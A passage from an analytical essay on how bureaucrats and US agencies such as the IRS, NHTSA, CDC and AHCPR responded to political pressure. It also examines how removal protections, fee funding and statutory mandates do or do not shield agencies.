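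*Bureaucrats’ willingness to resist democratic backsliding* (Lobo, Marinho and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments with 557 Brazilian treasury attorneys, run while a far-right president was in office. Many attorneys were willing to neglect undemocratic instructions, and fewer were willing to sabotage them. Attorneys who were not political appointees and who saw their role as autonomous were more willing to resist, especially through sabotage.

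The extra privacy of a list experiment makes its estimates less precise. With two groups of about 280 people, and answers that typically differ from the average by one statement, the margin of error would be around plus or minus 17 percentage points. List experiments of this size can show that resistance is common but cannot reliably rank small groups of officials.

*The Organizational Dynamics of Bureaucratic Resistance to Undemocratic Pressures* (Costa Silveira, Lotta and colleagues, 2026) uses a different design, a conjoint experiment, to test which working conditions encourage resistance. In a conjoint experiment, respondents judge imaginary situations whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate the effect of each feature separately. The respondents were 2,481 Brazilian federal officials, who made six evaluations each. The researchers registered their plan in advance,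 which made it harder to select convenient results afterward.

The experiment varied whether colleagues and an outside professional network supported the official, how much expertise the agency had, and whether staff could rely on safe channels for raising complaints. Support from colleagues or professional associations made officials more willing to resist openly, as did credible complaint channels. Disagreement among colleagues made officials less willing to resist in secret. The summary of results does not list expertise among the features that had an effect.

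These results support what officials said in interviews. Brazilian managers broke the staff's resistance when they stopped attacking whole agencies and began isolating individuals, which removed the support from colleagues that mattered in the experiment. Hidden resistance seems to have a different weakness, because an official who quietly ignores an order is in danger if her colleagues disagree with her and report her.

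The interviews and the experiment agree, but they are less independent than they look because Lotta helped conduct both, as well as the survey of the two kinds of silence. Researchers who have spent years interviewing officials about isolation may choose to test whether colleagues matter. Random assignment, however, limits how much their expectations could affect the results.

The bigger weakness is the low response rate. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the team invited 296,048 officials, about half of Brazil's federal civil service, so fewer than 1% completed the survey. This makes it hard to know whether the same features would influence the other 99%, although it doesn't bias the comparison between imaginary situations, because every respondent judged randomly varied ones. The team also ran the experiment in 2023, after Bolsonaro had left office, when officials could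 answer more freely but were no longer deciding whether to risk a disciplinary case.

Brazil may also be unusual. Guedes-Neto and Peters (2025), in *Bureaucratic Resistance in Times of Democratic Backsliding*, ran survey experiments with 942 officials in the United States, the United Kingdom and Brazil. They found considerable readiness to resist undemocratic policies in all three countries, strongest in Brazil and weakest in the United States. But interviewers in Brazil also found tenured officials who had stopped speaking up, so a high level of stated resistance does not guarantee that it will last.

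Officials can react differently to a real threat than they say they would to an imaginary one. *Career Civil Servants' Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding* (2025) studied civil servants whose government was pursuing a "legal overhaul". Those who saw a greater threat to democracy were more likely to intend to leave, and less likely to intend to speak up or put effort into their work. In Schuster and colleagues' imaginary scenario, most officials said they would object. The two studies measured different things in different settings, but the contrast is a reason to put less trust in surveys of intentions when they predict brave behavior.

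Officials also disagree about whether a government is doing anything wrong. The study of the legal overhaul challenges the assumption in earlier research that civil servants would recognize a threat to democracy. Bersch and Lotta deliberately interviewed only officials who had experienced political control and tried to resist it, although other parts of the Brazilian civil service were loyal to Bolsonaro's program. An official who stops raising objections may agree with the new minister's policies rather than be afraid or resigned.

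## Case histories of agencies under long attack

Hostility can take years to change how an agency works, and the changes can last for decades after the hostility ends. Surveys and experiments can miss this because they capture an agency at one moment. Four American agencies have records long enough to compare what overseers ordered with what staff did beyond those orders, and to follow what happened after the critics lost interest.

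### The Internal Revenue Service

The Senate Finance Committee held widely publicized hearings in 1997 and 1998 on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects US federal taxes. IRS employees told the senators that managers forgave companies' tax debts to advance their own careers and used criminal investigations to punish particular taxpayers. Congress passed a reform act in July 1998. According to *Report finds no evidence for claims of IRS misconduct* (Saldarini, 2000), investigators from Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found nothing to support the accusations. They finished ten months after the act became law. GAO's May 1999 review, *Tax Administration*, likewise found no supporting evidence in eight specific cases the witnesses had raised. It also found that the IRS did not systematically record how often staff canceled taxes without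 a legal basis, so the agency could not have cleared itself.

The IRS Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998 required the IRS to serve taxpayers better, and it made enforcement slower. Staff had to give people more notice and more chances to appeal before taking their money, document each step and get a more senior manager's approval. Managers could no longer use enforcement statistics to judge employees. Section 1203 listed ten offenses for which the IRS had to fire an employee unless the commissioner personally chose a lighter penalty. Two concerned employees' own tax returns, and the others included harassing a taxpayer, falsifying documents and willfully seizing property without the required signatures. Fogg argues in *Revisiting the Ten Deadly Sins* that the section sends IRS staff a chilling message because other officials who enforce tax law face no similar rule.

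The IRS has three main ways to enforce a tax debt. A seizure takes the taxpayer's property directly. A levy makes a third party, such as a bank or an employer, hand over the taxpayer's money. A lien is a legal claim on property that the taxpayer keeps. TRAC's *IRS Collection Enforcement* (2021) compiles the agency's own counts.

| Fiscal year | Seizures | Levies | Liens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 11,033 | 3,253,000 | 1,453,000 |
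| 1997 | 10,090 | 3,659,000 | 544,000 |
| 1998 | 2,307 | 2,503,000 | 383,000 |
| 1999 | 161 | 504,000 | 168,000 |
| 2000 | 74 | 220,000 | 288,000 |
| 2006 | 590 | 3,742,000 | 630,000 |
| 2011 | 776 | 3,749,000 | 1,042,000 |
| 2017 | 323 | 590,000 | 446,000 |

The IRS later revised some of its figures by as much as 300%, so small differences in the table mean little. But seizures fell by a factor of more than 130 between 1997 and 2000, which no revision of that size could explain.

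Section 1203 cannot have caused most of that fall, because the act took effect on July 22, 1998, ten weeks before the end of a fiscal year in which seizures dropped by 77%. Government Executive's *IRS employees, fearing for jobs, slow collections* (1999) reports about 5,000 seizures in the six months to March 1997, 1,150 in the same period a year later and 108 the year after that. The first drop therefore followed the opening hearings and came before Congress had passed anything. Either staff reacted to the public condemnation of their agency, or managers told them to hold back.

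Factors other than political attack better explain the declines in IRS levies and liens. Most of the fall in levies came after the 1998 IRS Restructuring and Reform Act, which required more warnings and appeals before the agency could take money. Liens dropped by more than 60% between 1992 and 1997, before the Senate hearings.

Staff shortages also contributed to the decline in enforcement. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2002) reports that staff time in field collection fell by 28% between 1996 and 2001, partly because the IRS lent collectors to offices that answered taxpayers' questions. Measuring enforcement actions per closed case removes much of this effect. The number of liens fell by 43%, but liens per closed case fell by only 6%, so nearly all of the decline came from collectors closing fewer cases. Levies per closed case fell by 64% and seizures per closed case by 96%, so a shortage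 of collectors cannot explain why those who remained almost never seized anything.

GAO's *Tax Administration* (2003) reports a 2002 survey of a random sample of 455 frontline auditors and collectors. Of these, 350 replied, and that 77% response rate is far higher than researchers usually get from officials under pressure. At least two thirds of respondents feared that a taxpayer would file an allegation against them and that they would be investigated. About 80% said section 1203 made their work take longer, and 67% of the collectors said it made them less likely to recommend a seizure. Half were not at all confident that they would escape discipline for an honest mistake.

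Few employees lost their jobs, and one wrote to GAO, "I acknowledge that my fears may be irrational." From July 1998 to September 2002 the IRS received 3,970 allegations under section 1203 and fired 71 people, 62 of them over their own taxes. Investigators upheld six of the 1,729 allegations of harassment or retaliation, and the IRS fired one employee as a result. It fired nobody for making a seizure without approval.

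The fears had some basis, because clearing an innocent person took so long. Investigations by the IRS averaged more than 200 days, and those by the Treasury's inspector general averaged more than 300. According to IRS officials, one tax representative routinely made allegations against enforcement staff whenever they contacted a client. Like Brazil's environmental officials, a collector could therefore dread an accusation even if she fully expected to be cleared. In March 1999 Commissioner Charles Rossotti told all staff that they need not fear for their jobs unless they willfully violated taxpayers' rights, but most were still afraid three years later.

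Other answers to the survey are evidence against a general chill. Roughly half or more of respondents said section 1203 had no effect on most audit steps, such as requesting documents. The number of individual returns that the IRS audited did fall by over 60% between 1996 and 2000, but staff shortages are a better explanation for that decline. More respondents also said the agency's reorganization had affected their work more than section 1203 had than said the opposite. At least 60% thought the section had done something to promote accountability and respect for taxpayers' rights.

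Some of the seizures the IRS stopped making were probably not worth making. GAO's *IRS Seizures* (1999) found that seizures before the act had a mixed record of targeting the worst offenders and bringing them into compliance. But by early 2000, GAO had concluded that the number had become "probably too low". In GAO's *Tax Administration* (2000), frontline staff attributed the drop to a lack of guidance about what counted as misconduct. Clear instructions might therefore have restored some seizures without a change in the law.

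The amount the IRS collected held up much better than its enforcement counts. *IRS Collection Performance* (2015), from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office inside the IRS that represents taxpayers, puts collections on unpaid tax bills at $29.91 billion in 1997 and $29.94 billion in 2000, although levies had fallen by 94%. Consumer prices rose by about 7% over those years, so collections fell by about 7% in real terms. Total collections can also hide a growing backlog. GAO estimated that by the end of 2001 the IRS had stopped pursuing about 1.3 million taxpayers who together owed $16.1 billion.

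Pressure eased in the early 2000s. Allegations about taxpayers' and employees' rights declined after 2000, according to a GAO follow-up, and in 2005 Commissioner Mark Everson presented the recovery of levies and liens as an achievement. Seizures never recovered, although section 1203 still applied to all three. One reason may be that a levy is a demand sent to a bank, whereas a seizure requires an officer to take somebody's belongings and get managers to approve it. The IRS may also have learned that it could collect nearly as much without seizures. GAO recommended that the IRS and the inspector general evaluate the section 1203 process together, but eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

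Researchers could easily misread the levy counts as well. Levies fell by 45% between 2010 and 2014, when the IRS had fewer collectors and had adopted a more flexible collection policy. In 2025, job cuts reduced enforcement more directly, and the agency opened more than 120,000 fewer audits than the year before, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*.

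### The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration

In 1966 Congress voted unanimously to create the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its main job was to write safety standards that would push carmakers to adopt technology they would not have adopted on their own. Congress added the power to recall defective cars almost as an afterthought. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) reports that the agency had reversed these priorities by the mid-1980s.

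Carmakers and other companies sued over NHTSA's new standards, and the agency lost six of the ten cases that courts decided between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practical, which was hard to supply because the standards were meant to bring in technology that few cars yet had. In 1972 a court struck down most of a rule on automatic restraints such as airbags but left in place a device that prevented a car from starting until the driver buckled up. Drivers hated the device, and in 1974 Congress banned it and gave itself a veto over further rules of this kind. The same law greatly strengthened NHTSA's power over recalls.

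President Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 promising to free the car industry from regulation. Within days his administration suspended rules that NHTSA had issued at the end of the previous presidency. It then required strict cost-benefit analysis and appointed Raymond Peck, a coal industry lobbyist, to head the agency. Layoffs and the threat of more drove out nearly a third of the professional staff. The operating budget fell from $259 million in 1979 to $211 million in 1988, a cut of about half after inflation.

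The clearest change that nobody ordered came before Reagan took office. By 1978 NHTSA had rewritten its procedures to give lawyers and policy analysts, instead of engineers, control over writing rules. It moved the head of its rulemaking office, who believed in the agency's original mission, to a remote research facility in Ohio. Mashaw and Harfst describe the new process as repetitive, fastidious and slow, and designed to protect the agency from judges, the White House and Congress. The change is an example of proceduralism, although the White House was also demanding more economic analysis by then.

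The political scientist Marissa Golden later interviewed staff about the Reagan years, and Mashaw and Harfst draw on her account. She found that staff still remembered the court defeats and the row over the starting device a decade later. They cared more about avoiding another embarrassment than about having a larger budget or a busier agency.

But appointees were responsible for much of what looked like staff caution. Engineers proposed a rule requiring child-resistant hooks in rear seats, at an estimated cost of one dollar per car. Peck kept sending the proposal back and asking for a hook that cost 97 cents. He never rejected it, so no one could challenge a refusal in court. Peck's successor, Diane Steed, also answered proposals with requests for more research, which could make the engineers look afraid to decide.

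The timing of NHTSA's retreat from rulemaking fits hostility from the courts better than hostility from Reagan, because the decline began before he took office. NHTSA issued an average of 49 final rules a year from 1967 to 1976 and 19 a year from 1977 to 1986, and by its own account no major new standard for cars took effect between 1974 and 1986. But Congress turned against the agency at almost the same time as the judges, so dates alone cannot separate their effects. Some decline was also likely in any case, because Congress had told NHTSA to base its first standards on existing ones, and those first standards were the easiest to write.

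The courts rescued the automatic restraint rule, an important safety standard, after politicians tried to kill it. NHTSA's parent department issued a new version in 1977, and an appeals court upheld it in 1979. Reagan's appointees rescinded it in 1981. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the rescission was arbitrary, which forced the government to reconsider. NHTSA credits the standard for seat belts and automatic restraints with about 73% of the lives saved in 2002 by safety technologies linked to its standards, most of them through seat belts.

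The courts and Congress probably started the retreat, and Reagan's appointees prolonged it. Mashaw and Harfst describe the retreat in later years as having more causes than it needed. Presidents, their appointees and a powerful House committee chairman with close ties to the car industry all opposed new rules, and opposition from any one of them might have been enough to keep the retreat going.

The law professor Cary Coglianese disputes this account. He told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that NHTSA had kept issuing a substantial number of rules, that recalls did not rise after it lost or won in court, and that judges had not overturned an unusual number of its rules. Mashaw and Harfst reply that most later rules had little effect. They cite a NHTSA study in which 50 of 59 standards had no demonstrated effect, or only a negligible one, on the cost or weight of passenger cars. However, the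 study lacked data on many standards, and some did not apply to ordinary cars, so the count of 50 partly reflects missing measurements.

Coglianese accepts that the number of rules fell after 1976, so this part of the history is fairly secure. The claim that recalls replaced rules is weaker. NHTSA oversaw recalls of about 15 million vehicles from 1966 to 1970 and over 39 million from 1976 to 1980, but there were also more cars on the road in the later period.

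Friendlier presidents did not revive the old approach. NHTSA's rulemaking stayed nearly dormant until about 2002, through both of Bill Clinton's terms. It recovered after Congress began ordering the agency to write particular rules, but these mostly required equipment that carmakers were already installing or planned to install, such as electronic stability control, so companies had little reason to sue. The agency's only court defeat over a safety rule in this period came in a suit by people who thought the standard was too weak. Recalls kept growing, and in some recent years they covered more vehicles than dealers sold new. A 2008 survey funded by Congress attributed only 2.4% of accidents to the condition of the vehicle, although one statistical study suggests that recalling a model cuts its accidents by about 10%.

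Mashaw and Harfst call this adaptation rather than failure, but they think that waiting for the industry may have led to deaths during the long dispute over airbags. The cooperative approach also suits the present government. In January 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on "vestigial" standards that may no longer serve a safety purpose, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Mobility Engineering's *WCX* (2026) reports that the agency's chief counsel has said it may return to negotiating some rules with companies and other interested parties.

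### Firearm research at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

In 1993 Arthur Kellermann and colleagues published a study of killings at home in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared victims' households with similar households nearby and found that the odds of a homicide were 2.7 times as high in households that kept a gun. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had funded the work through its injury center. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest gun owners' lobby, accused the center of campaigning for gun control and pressed Congress to abolish it.

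The critics had some evidence. The center's director, Mark Rosenberg, had told a journalist that he wanted the public to see guns as it had come to see cigarettes. CDC money had also helped pay for a newsletter that urged readers to campaign against the gun industry. Neither fact showed that Kellermann's results were wrong, but both made it easier to present the research as politics.

In 1996 the House of Representatives voted to cut $2.6 million from the CDC's injury center, the amount the center had spent on firearm research the year before. The final law restored the money but reserved it for work on brain injuries. Congress also added a sentence, usually called the Dickey Amendment after the Arkansas Republican Jay Dickey, which said that no injury-prevention money "may be used to advocate or promote gun control" but did not forbid research.

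The CDC nevertheless stopped funding almost all research on how to prevent gun injuries. It also dropped questions about guns in the home from its large annual health survey after 2004. In 2011 a spokesman told the *New York Times* that the CDC asked researchers it funded to notify it before they published anything involving firearms, and that it passed these notices on to the NRA as a courtesy. No law required any of this. Rosenberg lost his post in 1999, which must have made his colleagues more wary of gun research.

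The CDC kept publishing the number of gun deaths, and in 2002 it began building a system that combines police, medical and death records on violent deaths. States joined gradually until all fifty took part. But the agency avoided research on the causes of gun deaths and on what might reduce them. This was both strategic silence on the most contested part of the subject and anticipatory compliance.

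A lack of money would explain much of the same behavior. Congress had removed the sum that paid for the research, and any new study would have taken funds from work on falls, fires or car crashes. The cut's financial effect is hard to separate from its political message, since everyone at the center knew why Congress had chosen exactly $2.6 million. This case fits well with Carpenter's finding that agencies respond to budget changes as signals.

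Later events suggest that doubt about the meaning of the amendment was not the main obstacle to research. In January 2013, after the Sandy Hook school shooting, President Barack Obama directed the CDC to resume research on gun violence, and his administration stated that the amendment did not prohibit it. Congress refused his request for $10 million, and the agency did little. In 2018 a statement accompanying the annual spending law recorded the health secretary's view that the CDC had authority to study the causes of gun violence, but this too changed little by itself.

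In December 2019 Congress appropriated $25 million for research on gun violence, split equally between the CDC and the National Institutes of Health, and the CDC awarded new grants in 2020. Congress repeated the amount in each of the next four budgets. The Dickey Amendment stayed in the law throughout, so its wording had never prevented the research. But the new money also clearly signaled that the research was now politically safe, so the recovery fits the budget explanation and the fear explanation equally well.

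In a 2017 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, David Stark and Nigam Shah estimated how much research money each leading cause of death would receive if funding followed the number of deaths. Between 2004 and 2015, gun violence received 1.6% of the predicted amount. Young scientists had little reason to build a career on the subject, so when the money returned, there were fewer experienced researchers to use it than there would otherwise have been.

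### The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research

Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) in 1989 to find out which medical treatments work and to arrange for clinical guidelines that advise doctors on treating particular conditions. Expert panels produced 19 of these guidelines between 1992 and 1996. The panel on acute low back pain published its guideline in December 1994. It concluded that most patients recover within about a month without surgery, and it found little evidence for treating them with spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae together.

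Many spine surgeons were angry, and some helped set up a lobbying group that wanted Congress to close the agency. Their professional association had already criticized the methods of a research team that the agency funded. Sofamor Danek, a company that made screws for spinal operations, sued over the guideline and lost. Richard Deyo, who led the research team, and several colleagues described the campaign in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997 as an example of interest groups intimidating researchers. Deyo was a target of the campaign, so his account is not neutral.

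The surgeons probably could not have done so much damage at another time. Republicans had just won both houses of Congress and were looking for agencies to abolish, and many of them associated the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research with President Clinton's failed plan to reform health care. In 1995 House Republicans proposed to end its funding. The Senate kept the agency open, but with a budget about a fifth smaller than before.

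The agency stopped producing guidelines in 1996, although Congress had not ordered it to and the 1989 law still instructed it to arrange for them. Instead, it paid universities and other research groups to review all the studies on a treatment, and left medical societies, insurers and others to write recommendations based on the reviews. It also helped run a public database of guidelines that other organizations had written.

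The agency kept the scientific work and gave up making recommendations, a bargain much like the blame avoidance that Hood describes. The damage to its ability to reach and report correct findings was modest, since the reviews were public and often thorough. But a surgeon can more easily ignore a review that finds weak evidence for an operation than official advice not to perform it.

The agency may also have had ordinary reasons to stop writing guidelines. They were slow to produce and went out of date quickly. Paul Shekelle and colleagues examined 17 of them in 2001 and judged that 13 needed updating, seven of those substantially. An agency that had just lost a fifth of its budget might have dropped such a costly program even if it had not feared surgeons. It also did not give up recommendations completely, since it continued to support the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of outside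 experts that advises on screening tests and other preventive care under its own name.

The agency prospered after its retreat. In 1999 Congress renewed it as the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, dropping "policy" from its name. After a widely read report on deaths from medical errors appeared that year, Congress gave the agency new money for patient safety, and its budget soon passed the 1995 level. It did not return to writing treatment guidelines, even though the surgeons' campaign was long over. Giving up the guidelines did not protect the agency permanently. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would merge the agency into another office.

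### Comparing the cases

| Agency | What staff or managers did beyond their orders | Main rival explanation | After pressure eased |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | Avoided seizures | Slower legal procedure, and doubts about whether seizures worked | Levies recovered, but seizures did not |
| NHTSA | Gave lawyers and analysts control of rulemaking | The easiest rules came first, and appointees later blocked new ones | Rules returned, but they mostly followed industry practice |
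| CDC | Stopped funding research that the law allowed | Congress had taken away the money | Research resumed with new money |
| AHCPR | Stopped producing guidelines | A smaller budget, and guidelines that dated quickly | The budget recovered, but guidelines did not return |

The best evidence of risk aversion comes from the IRS, because GAO asked staff directly and seizures fell far more than cases did. Collectors also erred toward leniency, as Leaver's model predicts, because senators publicized the stories of people whom collectors had treated too harshly, while hardly anyone complained about uncollected debts. Rigidity under threat would have affected the audit staff in much the same way, but they reported weaker effects on their work.

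NHTSA in the 1970s is the clearest example of proceduralism, because its managers designed a slower process to survive outside review. Orders from appointees explain the agency's inaction in the 1980s at least as well as staff caution does. The CDC came closest to silence, but only on one subject, and a lack of money explains that silence about as well as fear does. AHCPR fits none of the three labels neatly. It gave up one task to keep the rest, which may simply have been a sensible decision about a program it could no longer afford.

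Agencies seem to have resumed lost work most easily when they had not found a substitute for it. The CDC had no substitute for its missing studies, and it resumed them within a year of the new appropriation. NHTSA had recalls, AHCPR had its evidence reviews, and the IRS had learned to rely on notices and payment plans. These substitutes brought less trouble than the old work, and staff built careers and routines around them. The four cases were chosen partly because they are well known, so this pattern is a suggestion for further research, not a finding.

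The choice of cases also exaggerates how often agencies retreat. Scholars and journalists write about the CDC and firearms because the agency backed down. An agency that carried on as before despite a hostile committee would rarely attract a case history, although Wood's study of the Environmental Protection Agency under Reagan is an exception.

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on scientific and technical questions from the early 1970s until the new Republican majority ended its funding in 1995. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw it, and its reports usually set out options instead of recommending one. In the 1980s its analysts angered supporters of Reagan's planned missile shield by doubting that the shield would work. That quarrel may have mattered less to the closure than the majority's wish to show that Congress could cut its own spending.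 The office had long left the final verdict to others, as the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) began to do a year later, but this caution did not keep Congress from closing it.

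## Legal and financial protections for agencies

The Office of Technology Assessment closed despite its caution. Lawmakers who want an oversight body to outlast its critics therefore often protect it with rules. They can limit a president's power to dismiss its leaders, fund it from outside the yearly budget, write its duties into law or place it outside any department. Each rule constrains only certain people, so a hostile leader in another position may be able to get around it.

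Most of these legal and financial rules protect an agency's existence better than its technical competence. An agency can keep its name, budget and legal powers while losing the staff, data and leadership it needs to reach correct findings.

### Fixed terms and protection from dismissal

For about ninety years, a US president could dismiss the head of an ordinary department at will but needed a legal reason to dismiss a member of most independent commissions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, was the model. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and its statute let the president remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A commissioner protected this way has less reason to fear making an unpopular decision. This is consistent with Leaver's finding that utility commissioners with longer terms were more willing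 to open reviews.

The rule goes back to 1933, when President Franklin Roosevelt fired FTC commissioner William Humphrey over policy. Two years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled the dismissal unlawful because it regarded the commission's work as partly legislative and judicial. Humphrey had died by then, so his estate received his back pay.

Since January 2025 President Trump has dismissed dozens of officials covered by such rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). They included the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Trump accused neither of misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Members of at least eight agencies sued. Lower courts reinstated several of them, but the Supreme Court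 suspended those orders while the cases continued. In July 2025, as Amy Howe reported on SCOTUSblog, the Court let Trump remove three of the five members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Slaughter spent most of the 15 months before the final ruling out of office, so the dismissals had much of their effect before anyone knew whether they were legal.

On June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that FTC commissioners' protection from being fired at will was unconstitutional, and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on his behalf. The FTC exercises that power because it writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies.

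| Officials | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Members of commissions that write binding rules, decide cases or sue | The president can probably dismiss them at will |
| Governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank | They keep their protection |
| Judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court | The Court left the question open |
| Leaders of bodies with no executive power | Congress may still protect them |
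| Officials whom agency heads appoint, and career civil servants | The Court did not decide |

The Court ruled on the Federal Reserve in a separate case, *Trump v. Cook*, on the same day. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the central bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes it as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let the governor, Lisa Cook, argue her case. The two accounts are compatible, since a hearing matters only if the president needs a reason to dismiss her.

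The legal position of accident investigators and testing bodies is unclear because they produce findings but issue no orders. The Supreme Court describes investigative power as "quintessentially executive" in one passage, but in another it cites an earlier case that treated powers of "an investigative and informative nature" as possible aids to Congress. It also says that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own work but may not impose them on the president. A protected fact-finding body may therefore be safest in the legislative branch, which already includes GAO, the congressional audit office. But the Office of Technology Assessment was also in the legislative branch, and this did not protect it when Congress became hostile.

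The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also make a commission harder to control by requiring a minimum number of members, called a quorum, before it can act, or by requiring some votes from the minority party. The Senate could then refuse to confirm new members until the president chose acceptable ones. Such rules can stop a captured commission from doing harm, but they also make it easy for a president who wants no action to keep the commission from acting. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between unions and employers, could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump had dismissed a member and left it without a quorum.

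### Money from outside the yearly budget

*Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organize regulators, reports that many scholars consider self-funding more important than protection from dismissal. An agency that needs a yearly appropriation has to keep the legislators who vote on it reasonably happy. Even when the money comes from user fees, which companies pay for an agency's services, legislatures usually keep control of it, so the agency still depends on them.

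Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their applications since 1992, and fees of various kinds now supply nearly half of its budget. During the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025, fees allowed reviewers to keep working on applications for which companies had already paid. But Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years and approve the spending annually. The FDA may also collect them only if Congress provides a minimum amount of ordinary funding, so deep cuts to that funding could also stop it from collecting the fees.

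Fees also cannot stop a superior from dismissing the staff they pay for. In April 2025 the health department, which oversees the FDA, began dismissing about 3,500 FDA employees. The department said it had spared drug reviewers and inspectors. If so, the fees may have helped to protect the reviewers, but they did little for the reviewers' support staff or employees doing other work.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget through fees on reactor owners and other licensees, but the money goes to the Treasury, and Congress decides each year how much the commission may spend. The fees therefore did not protect it in 1998, when Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for that decision, threatened to cut its budget by about a third because he thought it regulated too strictly. In 2000 the commission introduced a new inspection system that concentrated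 on the greatest risks. Domenici later credited his threat for the change, although the commission had started moving toward risk-based regulation several years before. The fees also did not prevent Trump from dismissing Christopher Hanson, one of its Democratic commissioners, in June 2025.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees lenders and other financial companies, has much stronger financial protection because Congress does not vote on its funding each year. Under the 2010 law that created the bureau, its director tells the Federal Reserve how much money the bureau reasonably needs, and the Fed must transfer that amount, up to a cap that Congress originally set at 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

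This arrangement protected the bureau from hostile legislators. House Republicans voted several times in the 2010s to bring the bureau into the yearly budget, but none of the proposals became law. Payday lenders then argued that the funding was unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court rejected their argument seven to two in 2024.

Funding from the Federal Reserve did not protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's work from its own leadership. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that a president could dismiss the bureau's director at will. Trump did so in February 2025 and put Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, in charge. Vought told staff to stop nearly all work and asked the Federal Reserve for no new money, saying that the bureau had enough in reserve. The bureau dropped more than a dozen cases against companies. In April its leaders tried to dismiss about 1,500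 of its 1,700 employees, but a federal judge blocked them. In July Congress also weakened the bureau's financial independence by lowering the cap on its funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

In November 2025, government lawyers further argued that the funding law let the Federal Reserve pay the bureau only from its profits, and that it had none because it had been losing money. The judge rejected this, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million. The funding rule and the courts had kept the bureau in existence, but most of its enforcement had stopped because Vought, who was entitled to request the money, did not want the work done. An ordinary appropriation might have served the bureau better in one respect, since Congress can specify what an agency must spend money on.

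Critics of fees worry instead that an agency may come to serve the companies that pay it. Carrigan and Poole found little empirical evidence for or against this claim. Some comes from the FDA, which negotiates its fee program with the drug industry and promises to meet review deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the corrected estimates were smaller.

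Even if the result is right, the cause may be the deadlines rather than the source of the money, and Congress could impose deadlines on a taxpayer-funded agency. Fees also influence which skills an agency develops. Until 2002, the FDA could spend drug fees on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring drugs already on sale, so the money strengthened the work that companies wanted done faster. The consumer bureau avoids this problem because the central bank funds it, rather than the companies it oversees.

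### A mandate written in law

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board has no fee income or guaranteed transfer of funds. Its main protection is a 1990 law that requires it to investigate accidental chemical releases that kill or seriously injure people or cause substantial property damage, and to report their causes to the public in writing. It is the only federal agency with this duty. It cannot fine anyone and relies on recommendations. Even with the statute in place, the board did not open until January 1998.

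President Trump has tried to abolish the Chemical Safety Board in six budget requests. The board's *Budget Request FY 2027* consists of two short paragraphs and asks for $0. In an Oregon Public Broadcasting report, Sherwood quotes the White House budget office calling the board "an unconstitutional independent agency" that duplicates the work of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the workplace safety regulator. In Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*, a former official of that regulator responds that regulators mainly check whether a company broke a rule. The board looks for causes that may fall outside any rule, such as tired workers or postponed maintenance.

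Congress rejected the first five requests. For fiscal 2026 the House proposed $8.2 million and the Senate $14.4 million, and they settled on $14 million, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The Senate passed the bill 82 to 15 and the House 397 to 28. These margins exaggerate the board's popularity, because the same legislation funded the EPA and several large departments, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* reports that the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, lobbied to keep the board.

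The board's technical competence has varied much more than its budget. During Trump's first term, the White House appointed only one new member, and a backlog of investigations grew until some were years old. An inspector general's report described by The Independent found that the board's leaders were in dispute, critical jobs were vacant and the board could not use all the money Congress had provided. According to the board's own accounts, it paid out about 85% of its budget from 2021 to 2023 and 98% in 2025, although some of the earlier gap may reflect bills that were not yet due.

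Recovery began in July 2022 under new leadership. Over the next three years the board published 22 reports on 24 incidents, and it cleared the backlog by December 2023, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Performance and Accountability Report* (2026). The current leaders wrote that account and blame their predecessors in it, but the number of reports is easy to check. The board recovered without a full set of members or a large increase in funding, which suggests that poor management had done at least as much damage as the White House's hostility.

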